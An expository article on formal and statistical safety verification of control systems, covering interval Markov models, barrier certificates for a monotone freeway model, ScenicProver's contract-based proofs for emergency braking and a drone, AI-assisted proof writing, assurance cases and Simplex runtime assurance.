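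The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. For each set of possible outcomes, the model checker uses the most harmful probabilities within these ranges that add up to 1. The researchers also divide the system's states into tiles, and when a tile can lead to several others, the model checker uses the worst one. If the chance of breaking the specification is still at most β, every system whose error rates lie within the ranges is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

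The remaining question is whether the new environment's error rates lie within the ranges. Peper and colleagues start from the belief that all error rates are equally plausible and update it with the new data. Suppose the old range for a certain mistake is 5% to 15%. If the mistake occurs in 10 of 100 new images, the updated belief that the true rate lies in the range is about 89%. If it occurs in 30 of them, the belief is practically zero. With 1 − γ standing for the belief that all the rates lie within their ranges, the guarantee has two layers:

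belief that [ probability of a safe run in the new environment ≥ 1 − β ] is at least 1 − γ.

For example, an engineer might be 90% sure that the system is safe in at least 95% of runs. γ describes uncertainty about the environment, while β describes how often the system may fail even if the environment fits the model. Wider ranges raise 1 − γ because a new environment is more likely to fit them, but they lower 1 − β because the model checker then covers worse cases.

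Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. From the far corner, the proven probability of success was 0.69. In a separate test of the validation step, the agent succeeded in every recorded run under unchanged conditions, and the belief that the model fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78. They then added a constant error to the estimates, large enough to reduce the success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the belief fell to zero in all ten cases. The researchers left out smaller errors because they could not determine whether those environments were outside the model, so the test does not show how well the method detects moderate changes.

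They also tested Mountain Car, and proved a 0.9991 probability of reaching the goal from some states. In the two states they report, the car is already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed. The method needs many observations for each tile, in this case 100 for each of the model's 1,008 tiles.

The algorithm calculates the intervals so that all those for one tile are correct with 95% confidence, but it doesn't adjust for there being 1,008 tiles. On average, up to 50 tiles could have at least one wrong interval. To be 95% confident in the whole model, the researchers would also have to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 1,008, which would widen every interval and lower the proven probability of success.

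A similar problem affects γ. The program calculates a separate belief for each tile, and the experiments report the median, so up to half the tiles may have a lower belief. Peper and colleagues describe the lowest value as a more conservative choice, but even that is too high for the system as a whole. The program updates each tile separately, so the belief that every tile fits is the product of the individual beliefs. For the 576 tiles in the target task, a belief of 0.99 in each gives a product of 0.003. The system might still be safe if a few tiles do not fit, especially if it rarely visits them. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating future checks on the states that carry the most probability in the safety calculation.

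## Freeway traffic: proof from samples when the system preserves order

On an ordinary stretch of freeway, adding traffic now never reduces traffic later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to prove safety from simulator queries, without reading the simulator's equations. When the method succeeds, it proves that traffic stays below a dangerous density forever, for every permitted inflow, with no ε or δ. The proof relies on a barrier certificate, which can be checked with a limited number of queries because the system preserves order.

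### A barrier certificate in one dimension

Suppose a stretch of road holds x cars. Every minute a tenth of them leave and 2 new ones arrive:

next x = 0.9x + 2.

The model allows fractions of a car. The stretch starts with at most 10 cars, and more than 30 is unsafe. Simulating it minute by minute can't cover unlimited time, but a barrier certificate can. This is a function B of the state, together with a threshold c, that meets three conditions:

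1. B is at most c at every starting state.
2. B is greater than c at every unsafe state.
3. Whenever B is at most c, it is still at most c one step later.

Here, B(x) = x with c = 30 is a valid certificate. The stretch starts with fewer than 30 cars, every unsafe state has more than 30, and a stretch with at most 30 cars has at most 0.9 × 30 + 2 = 29 a minute later, so the count never exceeds 30. For most nonlinear systems, as Samari and colleagues point out, failing to find a certificate does not prove that the system is unsafe.

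An engineer can check the first two conditions without knowing how traffic moves. The third depends on how traffic moves from infinitely many states. If the engineer doesn't know the rule 0.9x + 2 and can only query a simulator, any finite set of queries leaves some of those states untested.

### Random samples and whole runs

One option is to query random states between 0 and 30 and bound the share of states at which the third condition fails. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* does this for systems with random disturbances. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α₁ of the safe states have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of staying safe for one step. If B is a weighted sum of m fixed terms, the scenario theorem gives the sample size

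N ≥ (2 / (α₁α₂)) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1).

For ten terms, α₁ = α₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is about 358,000 samples.

Even a correct bound of this kind gives little information about whole runs. Suppose the road follows the same rule, except that whenever it holds between 19.85 and 20.15 cars, a bottleneck raises the number to 35 within a minute. This band makes up 1% of the range from 0 to 30, so 99% of the states are safe for one step. But the rule pulls every run towards 20, so every run enters the band within 47 minutes and becomes unsafe a minute later.

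The paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover every run, and proposes reapplying it at each step while the system operates. The example shows that this proposal is weak because the guarantee measures sets of states by volume, but a running system can spend most of its time in a tiny part of that volume. Even with an independent 1% risk of failure each minute, 45% of runs would fail within an hour.

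A limit that holds at every state does carry over to whole runs. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *LUCID*, describe a program that learns a certificate of this type from random transitions. B is never negative, is at most η at the start and at least 1 at unsafe states, and its expected value rises by at most r in one step from any state. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least

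1 − (η + rT).

With η = 0.01 and r = 0.001, this guarantees a 93% probability of safety over an hour of one-minute steps, but guarantees nothing after 990 minutes. The limit on the rise must again hold at infinitely many states, so LUCID assumes that the dynamics are smooth. Its result is correct only if an adjustable safety margin is large enough to cover the error in what it has learned.

### What a grid costs

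A known Lipschitz constant bounds the results between samples with certainty, as it did for the delivery robot's starting speeds. If the constant is 1, two queries prove the third condition. From 22.5 cars, the simulator returns 22.25, so every state between 15 and 30 leads to at most 22.25 + 7.5 = 29.75. From 7.5 cars, it returns 8.75, so every state between 0 and 15 leads to at most 8.75 + 7.5 = 16.25.

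Such grids grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they can't be used for a long freeway. If engineers divide the freeway into n segments and record the density of each, a grid with ten points per axis has 10^n points. Even with two points per axis, a hundred segments need 2^100 queries, or about 10^30.

Grids can also require many samples in two dimensions. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, studied a related certificate called a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every run and so proves that the system settles down. For one oscillator with two variables, an earlier method had used 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million evenly spaced samples. Hsieh and colleagues' program needed fewer than 500 because it added samples only where the existing ones were inconclusive. On some other systems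 with two or three variables, the program still reached its limit of 500,000 samples.

The number of sample points needed also depends on the Lipschitz constant. For a pendulum balanced by a neural network, the constant was around 10,000, because the network reacted very sharply. The other systems in that group had constants between about 10 and 100. A constant a hundred times larger requires points a hundred times closer together, which in two dimensions means 10,000 times as many. The program stopped without a conclusive result for the pendulum, although a separate check using the equations showed that the function it had found was correct.

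### Why one corner is enough

A system is *monotone* if raising some of its state variables or inputs never lowers any state variable at the next step. In symbols, with f for the step from one state to the next,

x ≤ y and u ≤ v imply f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v),

where x ≤ y means that no component of x is larger than the same component of y. The single stretch of road is monotone because 0.9x + 2 rises with x. One query at 30 cars returns 29, so every state below 30 also leads to at most 29. This requires no Lipschitz constant, and it works just as well in many dimensions, because a box of states has a single upper corner however many sides it has.

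The freeway that Alavi and colleagues studied has 1,000 segments in a row. The flow from one segment to the next is the smaller of what the first can send and what the second can accept. At density q, a segment can send 15(1 − e^(−0.07q)) and accept 15(1 − (q/50)³). Each step moves half of this flow. Every segment starts with a density of at most 5, and the inflow at the entrance can take any value from 0 to 7.5 at each step. The freeway is unsafe if any segment's density exceeds 40. Extra cars in one segment either move on to the next or hold back those behind, so they never reduce the density anywhere else.

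A single corner can be checked by hand with these equations. When every segment has a density of 10 and the inflow is 7.5, each segment sends 7.55 and the next has room for 14.9. The first segment's density falls to 9.97, and the others receive as much as they send and stay at 10. By monotonicity, a freeway with a density of at most 10 in every segment will stay that way for any allowed inflow. All the starting states satisfy this condition, so one query proves that the density never gets near 40.

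The corner has to be well chosen. When the density is 40 in every segment, a segment can accept only 7.32, less than the inflow, so the density in the first segment rises to 40.09. A single step from that corner therefore doesn't prove that the freeway stays safe.

### Searching for the certificate

Alavi and colleagues' program doesn't know in advance which corner will work. It divides the state space into boxes and trains a neural network to serve as B. For each box, it checks one statement at two corners:

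if B(lower corner) ≤ c, then B(f(upper corner, highest input)) ≤ c.

If B is above c at the lower corner, it is above c throughout the box, and the third condition requires nothing there. Otherwise, every state in the box moves to a state no higher than the one the upper corner moves to, so the check covers the whole box. For starting states, the program checks upper corners, and for unsafe states, it checks lower corners.

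This argument requires B itself to rise with density, so the network uses only non-negative weights and operations that preserve order, such as taking a maximum. One of its branches depends only on the fullest segment. Alavi and colleagues prove that an order-preserving certificate exists for every safe monotone system in which adding more to an unsafe state always leaves it unsafe. One such certificate gives a low value to every reachable state and every state below a reachable one, and a high value to all other states.

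If every corner check passes, training produces a proof. If some fail, the program divides or shrinks the boxes and trains again, and it may eventually stop without a proof.

The program can also look K steps ahead. The third condition then requires that if B has been at most c for K steps in a row, it is at most c at the next step. The program can then use one large box containing all the safe states. If a run has been safe for the last K steps, its densities K steps ago were at most 40, so its densities now are no higher than those of a freeway that started with 40 in every segment and has had the maximum inflow since. If K is large enough, that jam has cleared. A separate simulation from the fullest starting state covers the first K steps of every run.

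On a road with two segments, the program found a proof in 0.05 seconds with four boxes when it looked 100 steps ahead. When it looked only one step ahead (K = 1), it needed 103,000 boxes. The increase is due more to how the program divides boxes than to the road, because the published equations show that a density of 18 in both segments gives a corner that works in one step. At that density, the inflow is 8.3 and each segment sends 8.35.

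### The results

The program certified the 1,000-segment freeway in 542 seconds, with K = 50,000 and 151,001 samples. The table shows this result alongside some of the others:

| System | State variables | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Interacting populations | 100 | 2 | 107 | 10 s |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
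| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Oscillators linked like a European power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |

For the oscillators, the program also designed the controller that keeps them safe.

In every published result, the number of samples equals 3K + n + 1, where n is the number of state variables. For the freeway, looking ahead accounts for 150,000 samples and the number of segments for only about 1,000. But K can itself grow with the size of the system, since a long road takes longer to clear than a short one. K was 100 for the two-segment road, and in the ribosome model it doubled from 2,500 to 5,000 when the number of sites doubled. Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows at most linearly with n if the largest K and the number of boxes are fixed in advance. The theorem limits how many queries the program makes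 before it stops, but the program may stop without finding a certificate.

For the 100 interacting populations, a grid method based on a Lipschitz constant would have needed at least 2^100 samples. It handled two populations with a million samples, failed to finish within 12 hours for three, and ran out of memory at 50. The grid method did not use the fact that the system is monotone, so the comparison shows how much knowing this helps. It is weaker evidence about difficult monotone systems, because the freeway is an easy case. Even at the maximum inflow, traffic settles at a density of about 10, a quarter of the limit.

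### Conditions on the proof

The unsafe states must be "too much" states, meaning that adding more to an unsafe state never makes it safe. Upper limits on densities, concentrations and queue lengths often fit this condition. "Too little" works the same way with the corners reversed, and two separate proofs can show that a quantity stays between two limits. Collisions don't fit, because a car dangerously close to another becomes safe again once it is further along the road.

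The queries must also be exact. In the one-query proof above, 999 segments return a density of exactly 10, so even the smallest error could hide an increase. And the engineers must be able to start the system in any state they choose. Nobody can fill every segment of a real freeway to a density of 40, so the proof applies to the simulator and does not close the simulation gap.

Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems*, do without the simulator and work from recorded runs. If a recorded run started with at least as much traffic in every segment as a new run, and its inflow was never lower, then the new run stays below it at every step. Often nobody knows what the inflow was. Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues then widen the margin using Lipschitz constants, by

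L_w · D · (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_x^(t−1))

after t steps. Here D is the largest possible difference between two inflows, L_w limits the effect of the inflow on the next state, and L_x limits the effect of the current state. For the 1,000-segment freeway, D is 7.5, L_w is 0.5 and L_x is at least 1. The margin therefore grows by at least 3.75 at every step and reaches 37.5 after ten, nearly the whole distance from an empty road to the danger limit. The method suits systems in which the effect of a disturbance fades quickly.

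### Whether data can confirm monotonicity

A single experiment can refute monotonicity by finding two states, one at least as high as the other in every variable, whose successors are in the wrong order. Random samples can't confirm monotonicity, for the same reason that they couldn't confirm DryVR's learned bounds for every pair of runs. They show only that exceptions are rare, and the exceptions may include the pairs this proof depends on, those that include a corner of a box.

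Establishing monotonicity therefore requires knowledge of the system. For the freeway, monotonicity follows from the model's equations, so the system is a black box only in the sense that the program does not use them. For a real road, engineers would have to infer monotonicity from how traffic behaves, and they could be wrong. At a fork, for example, a queue for one exit can block drivers heading for the other, so more traffic on the first exit can mean less on the second.

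Traffic controls can also break the order. Suppose a signal on the entrance ramp of the single stretch lets in 8 cars a minute while the stretch holds at most 25, and 1 car a minute when it holds more. At the corner, with 30 cars, the simulator returns 0.9 × 30 + 1 = 28, so the check passes. The stretch can still exceed 30 cars, because 25 cars lead to 0.9 × 25 + 8 = 30.5. A run that starts with 10 cars exceeds 30 in the nineteenth minute.

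Alavi and colleagues reply that monotonicity is less restrictive than it looks, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. One way to do this is to track an upper and a lower estimate of every variable. Influences that preserve order use the matching estimate, and influences that reverse it use the opposite one. For the stretch with the signal, this gives

next upper = 0.9 · upper + inflow(lower)

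next lower = 0.9 · lower + inflow(upper).

The number of variables doubles, which is manageable, but the estimates can become very loose. Lower and upper estimates that start at 0 and 10 cars drift towards 10 and 80, even though the stretch never holds more than 30.5. The upper estimate is always calculated as if the signal were responding to an emptier road than the real one.

The embedding also requires engineers to know how the two influences separate, and a black box doesn't provide that information. The simulator returns 0.9x + inflow(x) for one value of x, but it cannot use one value in the first term and another in the second. Constructing a tighter embedding can require finding the highest value of an unknown function over a range of states, which monotonicity was supposed to avoid. Alavi and colleagues tested only systems that were already monotone without an embedding.

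### One recording of a linear system

Linearity is another structural property that can replace dense sampling. A system is linear if each state is a fixed weighted sum of the previous state and the input. In 2005, Willems and three colleagues proved that one sufficiently varied recording of such a system determines everything it can do, provided the inputs can influence every part of the state. This result is now known as the *fundamental lemma*. Samari and colleagues describe a family of verification methods based on it, which need one continuous recording instead of many separate runs.

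Suppose the single stretch follows the rule next x = 0.9x + u, where u is the number of cars that arrive, and the engineer knows only that the rule is linear. The recording has two steps:

- With 10 cars and 2 arrivals, the next number is 11.
- With 11 cars and 5 arrivals, the next number is 14.9.

Adding the two steps predicts what happens in a situation the engineer has never observed. With 21 cars and 7 arrivals, the next number of cars must be 11 + 14.9 = 25.9, which matches the true rule. Other weighted sums of the two steps give the result for every other combination of cars and arrivals. The engineer can then check a barrier certificate for all these combinations without writing down the rule.

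The recorded steps have to vary enough to identify the rule. If the stretch had stayed at 20 cars with 2 arrivals a minute, every step would have been the same, and the rule 0.5x + 5u would have fit just as well. But with 6 arrivals, that rule predicts 40 cars instead of the true 24. Engineers can test for enough variation with a rank condition, which requires as many independent recorded steps as there are state variables and inputs together. A linear system with 1,000 state variables and one input needs at least 1,001 steps, compared with 2^1000 or more for a grid.

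The rank condition checks that the data are varied, not that the system is linear. Further steps that don't match the prediction can refute linearity, but as with monotonicity, no finite number of steps can confirm it. Measurement errors can also make the predictions wrong. If the engineer misreads the 11 as 11.1, the two steps imply that with 2 arrivals a minute the stretch will settle at about 24.6 cars instead of the true 20. Engineers who know a limit on the errors can guard against this by proving the specification for every linear rule that fits the data within that limit.

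Other methods extend the idea to some nonlinear systems. Casablanca and colleagues mention TRUST, a program that works from data on systems with polynomial equations, but here too the engineer has to know beforehand that the equations are polynomials. The 1,000-segment freeway is not linear, because a segment with a density of 40 can accept only half as much traffic as one with a density of 10. That limit never takes effect in light traffic, so a recording made then contains no evidence of it, however much the inflow varies.

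## Emergency braking and drone flight: combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Monotonicity and linearity help only if they hold for the whole system, and a car that has to brake for the one ahead is unlikely to have either. But some parts of the car are simple enough for a proof, and others come with a manufacturer's guarantee. Contracts let engineers use different evidence for each part and then calculate what it implies for the whole car. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and assumptions in this way, and applies it to an emergency-braking system and a drone.

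### One contract for each part

The car must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance, and a filter passes on the middle of the three readings. A controller sets the throttle, but a safety filter overrides the controller and brakes fully whenever the measured distance falls below a danger threshold.

A trace satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee G if A ⇒ G, meaning that G holds or A does not. For example, the radar's contract guarantees a reading within 0.1 metres of the true value if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. If the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, the assumption is false, so any reading satisfies the contract.

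| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Car ahead at least 1.8 m wide | Distance correct to within 0.1 m | Assumed |
| Laser | No rain or snow | Distance correct to within 0.1 m | Assumed |
| Median filter | None | Returns the middle reading | Proved |
| All of perception | Narrow car ahead, or rain or snow | Distance correct to within 0.1 m | Tested in simulation |
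| Speedometer | None | Speed correct | Assumed |
| Safety filter | None | Full braking below the danger threshold | Proved |
| Brakes | None | Full braking cuts speed by 0.9 m/s per time step, or to zero | Assumed to hold in 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence |

The camera has no contract. It represents a neural network that works well in practice but comes with no guarantee, although in the experiment it only adds a little random noise to the true distance. Behind a wide car in dry weather, the radar and the laser are both correct to within 0.1 metres. If the camera reads higher or lower than both, the middle of the three readings comes from the radar or the laser. Otherwise, the middle reading is the camera's, and it lies between two accurate ones. Perception is therefore accurate in these conditions, whatever the camera does.

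ScenicProver generates the theorem from the contract, the user supplies a proof, and a program called Lean checks every step of the proof. ScenicProver can translate only simple arithmetic code without loops into Lean, but this is enough for the two filters.

One more proof connects the parts to the requirement for the whole car. It shows that the gap stays above 5 metres if the distance is accurate, the safety filter brakes in time and the brakes work. This step is called *refinement*. One contract refines another if it needs no extra assumptions and every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Any probability bound for the stronger contract therefore also holds for the weaker one.

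### How the bounds combine

Suppose the perception contract holds in at least a share p₁ of runs and the brake contract in at least p₂. By the union bound, even if their failures are related,

P(both hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If engineers collected the two pieces of evidence independently, with confidences c₁ and c₂, then both bounds are correct with confidence at least c₁ × c₂. A proved contract has a probability and a confidence of 1, so adding it doesn't lower the combined probability or confidence.

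For ten components, each with a bound of 99.9% at 99.9% confidence, the result is

10 × 0.999 − 9 = 0.99, with confidence 0.999^10 ≈ 0.990.

A system of ten components could fail ten times as often as any one of them, and its bound is about ten times as likely to be wrong. If each component is at 90%, the bound for the system is zero.

To claim 99.9% for the whole system at 99.9% confidence, the engineers would need about 99.99% at 99.99% confidence for each component. By the zero-failure formula, that takes about 92,100 clean runs per component, whereas 6,905 clean runs of the whole system would support the same system-level claim. Testing a system in parts therefore requires more runs, unless proofs or existing evidence cover some of the parts.

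### Testing only where no proof applies

Perception has two contracts, a proved one for wide cars in dry weather and a tested one for everything else. Vin and colleagues introduce an operation called *weak merge* for such cases. The merged contract assumes that at least one of the two assumptions holds and guarantees at least one of the two guarantees. Let a be the probability of the conditions that the proof covers, and p₂ the bound for the rest. The merged contract then holds with probability at least

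a + (1 − a) · p₂.

The proof covers about 35% of situations, and the tests gave a bound of 93.34% for the others, so the merged bound is about 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9334 = 0.957.

Since nobody knows *a* exactly, ScenicProver accounts for it when counting passes. It draws a random situation and checks the weather and the width of the car ahead, neither of which changes during a run. If the proof covers that situation, ScenicProver counts a pass without simulating; otherwise, it runs the simulation. After all the draws, it calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound from the total.

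### The braking experiment

Vin and colleagues gave the method eight hours of computing time and compared it with a baseline that simulated every situation:

| | Baseline | Weak merge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Runs simulated, among those counted | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs with a perception failure | 220 | 197 |
| Observed success rate of perception | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception (99.9% confidence) | 92.55% | 95.59% |
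| Lower bound for the car (99.8% confidence) | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the combination rule. The assumed 99% for the brakes lowers the bound by one percentage point, and two confidences of 99.9% multiply to 99.8%. Even under the better bound, the car could break its contract in about one run in 18.

The baseline tested only perception and then added the same assumption about the brakes, as the detailed output in the appendix shows, although Vin and colleagues describe it as a test of the whole system. A test of the whole car would have counted as failures only the runs in which the gap shrank to 5 metres or less. A reading that is wrong by 0.2 metres breaks the perception contract but may do no harm, so a whole-system test could have given a much better bound than 91.55%, and possibly a better one than 94.59%.

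The two columns also differ more than they should. Both analyses estimate the probability that perception is accurate in a random run of the same scenario, but perception failed in 6.1% of the baseline's runs and only 3.6% of the other's. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Counting more runs should only narrow the margin between the observed rate and the bound, which fell from 1.33 percentage points to 0.84. That accounts for about half a point of the three-point improvement, and the rest comes from the unexplained difference in failure rates.

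The gap may arise because the simulated radar or laser sometimes breaks its limits even in good conditions. The baseline would include the resulting failures, while the weak merge would exclude them by assumption. To explain the whole gap, perception would have to fail in about 7.5% of the situations that the proof covers, and the 94.59% bound would then rest on a false assumption. The two experiments may also have differed in some way that the output does not record.

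### The drone experiment

The drone example gives a clearer comparison. An inspection drone has to stay more than 1 metre from a wall and the floor, but make progress towards them while it is still far away. It makes two estimates of its position, one from satellite signals and one from camera images combined with motion sensors. For safety, it uses whichever estimate puts it closer to the obstacle. A program limits its speed of approach, in metres per second, to the measured clearance in metres minus 3.2, so a drone that measures a clearance of 4 metres may approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second.

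Both position sensors are accurate to within 0.3 metres if satellite reception is good and the wind is no stronger than 6 metres per second. The proof covers flights within these limits and within similar wind limits for the drone's motors. This time the baseline tested the whole system, and neither analysis found a failure. In eight hours, the baseline simulated 1,752 flights, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of a flight without failure, at 99.9% confidence. The combined analysis simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 as covered by the proof, which raised the bound to 99.81%.

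The maximum failure rate therefore fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. Each simulation took about 16 seconds, so plain testing would have taken about 17 hours to reach the same bound. The proof saved nine hours of computer time, but it requires assuming that the sensors and motors always perform as stated within their limits.

### What cheaper proofs change

Saving nine hours of simulation would not justify spending weeks on a proof. Writing the braking proofs by hand took Vin and colleagues significant time. For the drone, which they considered similarly complex, the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. The researchers did not have to trust the agent, because ScenicProver generated the theorems and Lean checked the proofs.

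Verification now takes less work in other fields too. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify another kernel, xv6, in 102 days, including the time to develop their method. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, for a kernel of 6,657 lines. The two researchers still had to design the plan and the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes a workflow in which agents also write the specifications. It produced over 1,200 theorems about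 three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

When proofs take little effort, engineers can divide a system more finely, cover more conditions and prove everything again after a change, but they still have to decide what to prove. The project behind Anthropic's report used each library's existing test program as the specification and proved that the test program never crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small library that reads data in chunks. Its test program opens a data file, reads from it once and closes it. This never crashes, so the proof succeeds. The proof is correct but does not cover programs that read twice. If a user reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

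*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends particular care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof, because a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. It calls a mismatch between the specification and the published standard the largest remaining risk. One such mismatch had let an error into the project's implementation of an encryption scheme.

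The model of the environment can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on the official mathematical description of the processor and found a bug in it. In another project, ten AI agents wrote a data-compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running more than 105 million automated tests against that program. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found one in the software that runs every Lean program, which the proof assumes is correct. They also crashed a part of the program that nobody had verified.

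These findings show both the value and the limits of proofs, because the errors lay outside the statements that the agents had proved. In the braking system, the corresponding places to look for errors are the seven contracts in the table, the simulator, and the conditions attached to the requirement for the whole car.

### When the contract holds but the car crashes

The requirement for the whole car has its own assumptions. The car starts from a standstill, more than a set distance behind the car ahead. Neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second (about 12 miles per hour), and the car ahead never slows by more than 0.9 metres per second in one time step, the most that full braking achieves.

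A run that breaks one of these assumptions satisfies the contract, even if it ends in a crash. For example, the contract guarantees nothing if the car ahead hits a truck and stops instantly. The figure of 94.59% is a bound on the probability of "A ⇒ G", not on the probability that the car keeps its distance. If 30% of real journeys broke an assumption and the car crashed in all of those journeys, the contract could still hold in every run. To draw conclusions about safety from the bound, engineers also need to know how often the assumptions hold.

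The combination rule similarly requires both bounds to refer to the same distribution of runs. If the engineers measured the brakes on a dry track, the assumed 99% does not apply to a scenario that includes snow. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that when engineers combine statistical guarantees, they have to keep the assumptions behind each one.

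This also weakens one of the main arguments for contracts, which is that engineers need to recheck only the component that changed, as Vin and colleagues say. That is true of proofs that hold for every possible input. But a tested bound on perception may fail when the controller changes, because the car then gets into different situations. The error limits for the taxiing aircraft could fail for the same reason.

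### Independent evidence and trusted sensors

ScenicProver multiplies confidences, which is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Vin and colleagues point out that a single simulated run can provide evidence about several contracts, in which case the pieces are not independent. The resulting error is small, though. Without independence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so two bounds at 99.9% give a combined confidence of at least 1 − 0.001 − 0.001 = 99.8%, almost exactly the product. Even for ten bounds, both rules give about 99.0%.

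A mistake that affects several contracts is more serious. If the simulator makes snow too easy to see through, the bound for every contract tested in it may be too high, and none of the confidence levels account for this. Vin and colleagues state that their results hold for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

The sensor limits deserve more suspicion than the other assumptions because the weak merge runs no tests in the conditions they cover. If a manufacturer's limit is wrong, the analysis will not reveal it. Sixty simulated runs in those conditions would be enough to give a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure if perception failed in 7.5% of the covered situations. This check would test only the simulated sensors, so the engineers would still have to compare the real ones with their specifications.

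### Assurance cases

ScenicProver prints its result as a tree, with the requirement for the whole car at the top and a proof, a test or an assumption at the end of each branch. This is a simple *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, which developers submit to regulators in fields such as aviation and defence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the usual parts. A *claim* states a property, such as "the train is safe". *Evidence* supports the claim, and an *argument* is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough. A *defeater* is a recorded doubt about a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument.

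Critics worry that a tidy structure can make weak premises look strong. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that assurance cases often contain unstated assumptions, which can lead to false confidence. The people who build a case also want it to succeed, which can lead to confirmation bias, and *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example. Measuring confidence does not necessarily help, because developers can manipulate the measures to create an illusion of rigour (*Defeater Cards*, 2026).

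ScenicProver avoids part of this problem because its tree labels every assumption as "Assumed". In the braking case, the radar, laser, speedometer and brakes all carry that label. But the tree doesn't include reasons for believing the assumptions, and the figure at the top is given to two decimal places regardless of how good those reasons are.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias and recommends that developers search systematically for defeaters and record the search as part of the case. Outside reviewers also help, but they usually join late in development. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes reasons to think that a claim is false from reasons to doubt the support for it. For the braking car, a run in which the gap shrinks to 4 metres while every assumption holds would be a reason of the first kind, and learning that nobody had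 tested the brakes on snow would be one of the second.

The reply works only if somebody searches seriously, but the 2025 taxonomy reports that practitioners often struggle with this because they lack a structured method. *Assurance 2.0* suggests writing a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. Someone arguing that the braking car is unsafe could start by checking the weather and the width of the car ahead in each of the baseline's 220 perception failures. A single failure behind a wide car in dry weather would prove that the simulated radar or laser had broken its limit.

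## Fighter aircraft with a trusted backup: runtime assurance

In the emergency-braking system, a small safety filter applied the brakes whenever the measured distance fell too low, whatever command the main controller gave. Engineers could prove this without analysing the main controller. This is an example of *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor checks the system while it operates and overrides dangerous commands. F-16 fighters have carried such a system since 2014, in which the human pilot is the unverified controller. More recently, the US Air Force has let machine-learned controllers fly a modified F-16 within automatic safety limits.

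### The Simplex architecture

Seto and colleagues described the best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, in 1998, and Sha made the general case for it in 2001. A *primary controller* performs well but is unverified. A *backup controller* is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the system safe. A *decision module* monitors the state and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. Researchers who train controllers by trial and error call this kind of protection a *shield* and often use it during training too.

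*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verification gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the verification when they change that controller, whereas they would have to restart a count of clean runs.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the wall. If it is 1 metre away and moving towards the wall at 2 metres per second, it is obeying the rule but can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes *admissible* states, which satisfy the rules now, from *recoverable* states, where the backup can keep the system safe from then on.

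The robot's backup is full braking, which slows it by at least 0.8 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v takes at most v²/1.6 metres, so a state is recoverable if

d − v²/1.6 ≥ 0.5.

At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 3.0 metres. If the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, it also has to look one step ahead. Suppose the robot is 3.3 metres away at that speed:

- If the primary controller's command is to hold the speed, the robot will be 3.1 metres away after 0.1 seconds. It will still need 3.0 metres, so the module lets the command through.
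- If the command is to accelerate by 1 metre per second every second, the robot will be 3.10 metres away at 2.1 metres per second. It will then need 3.26 metres, so the module brakes instead.

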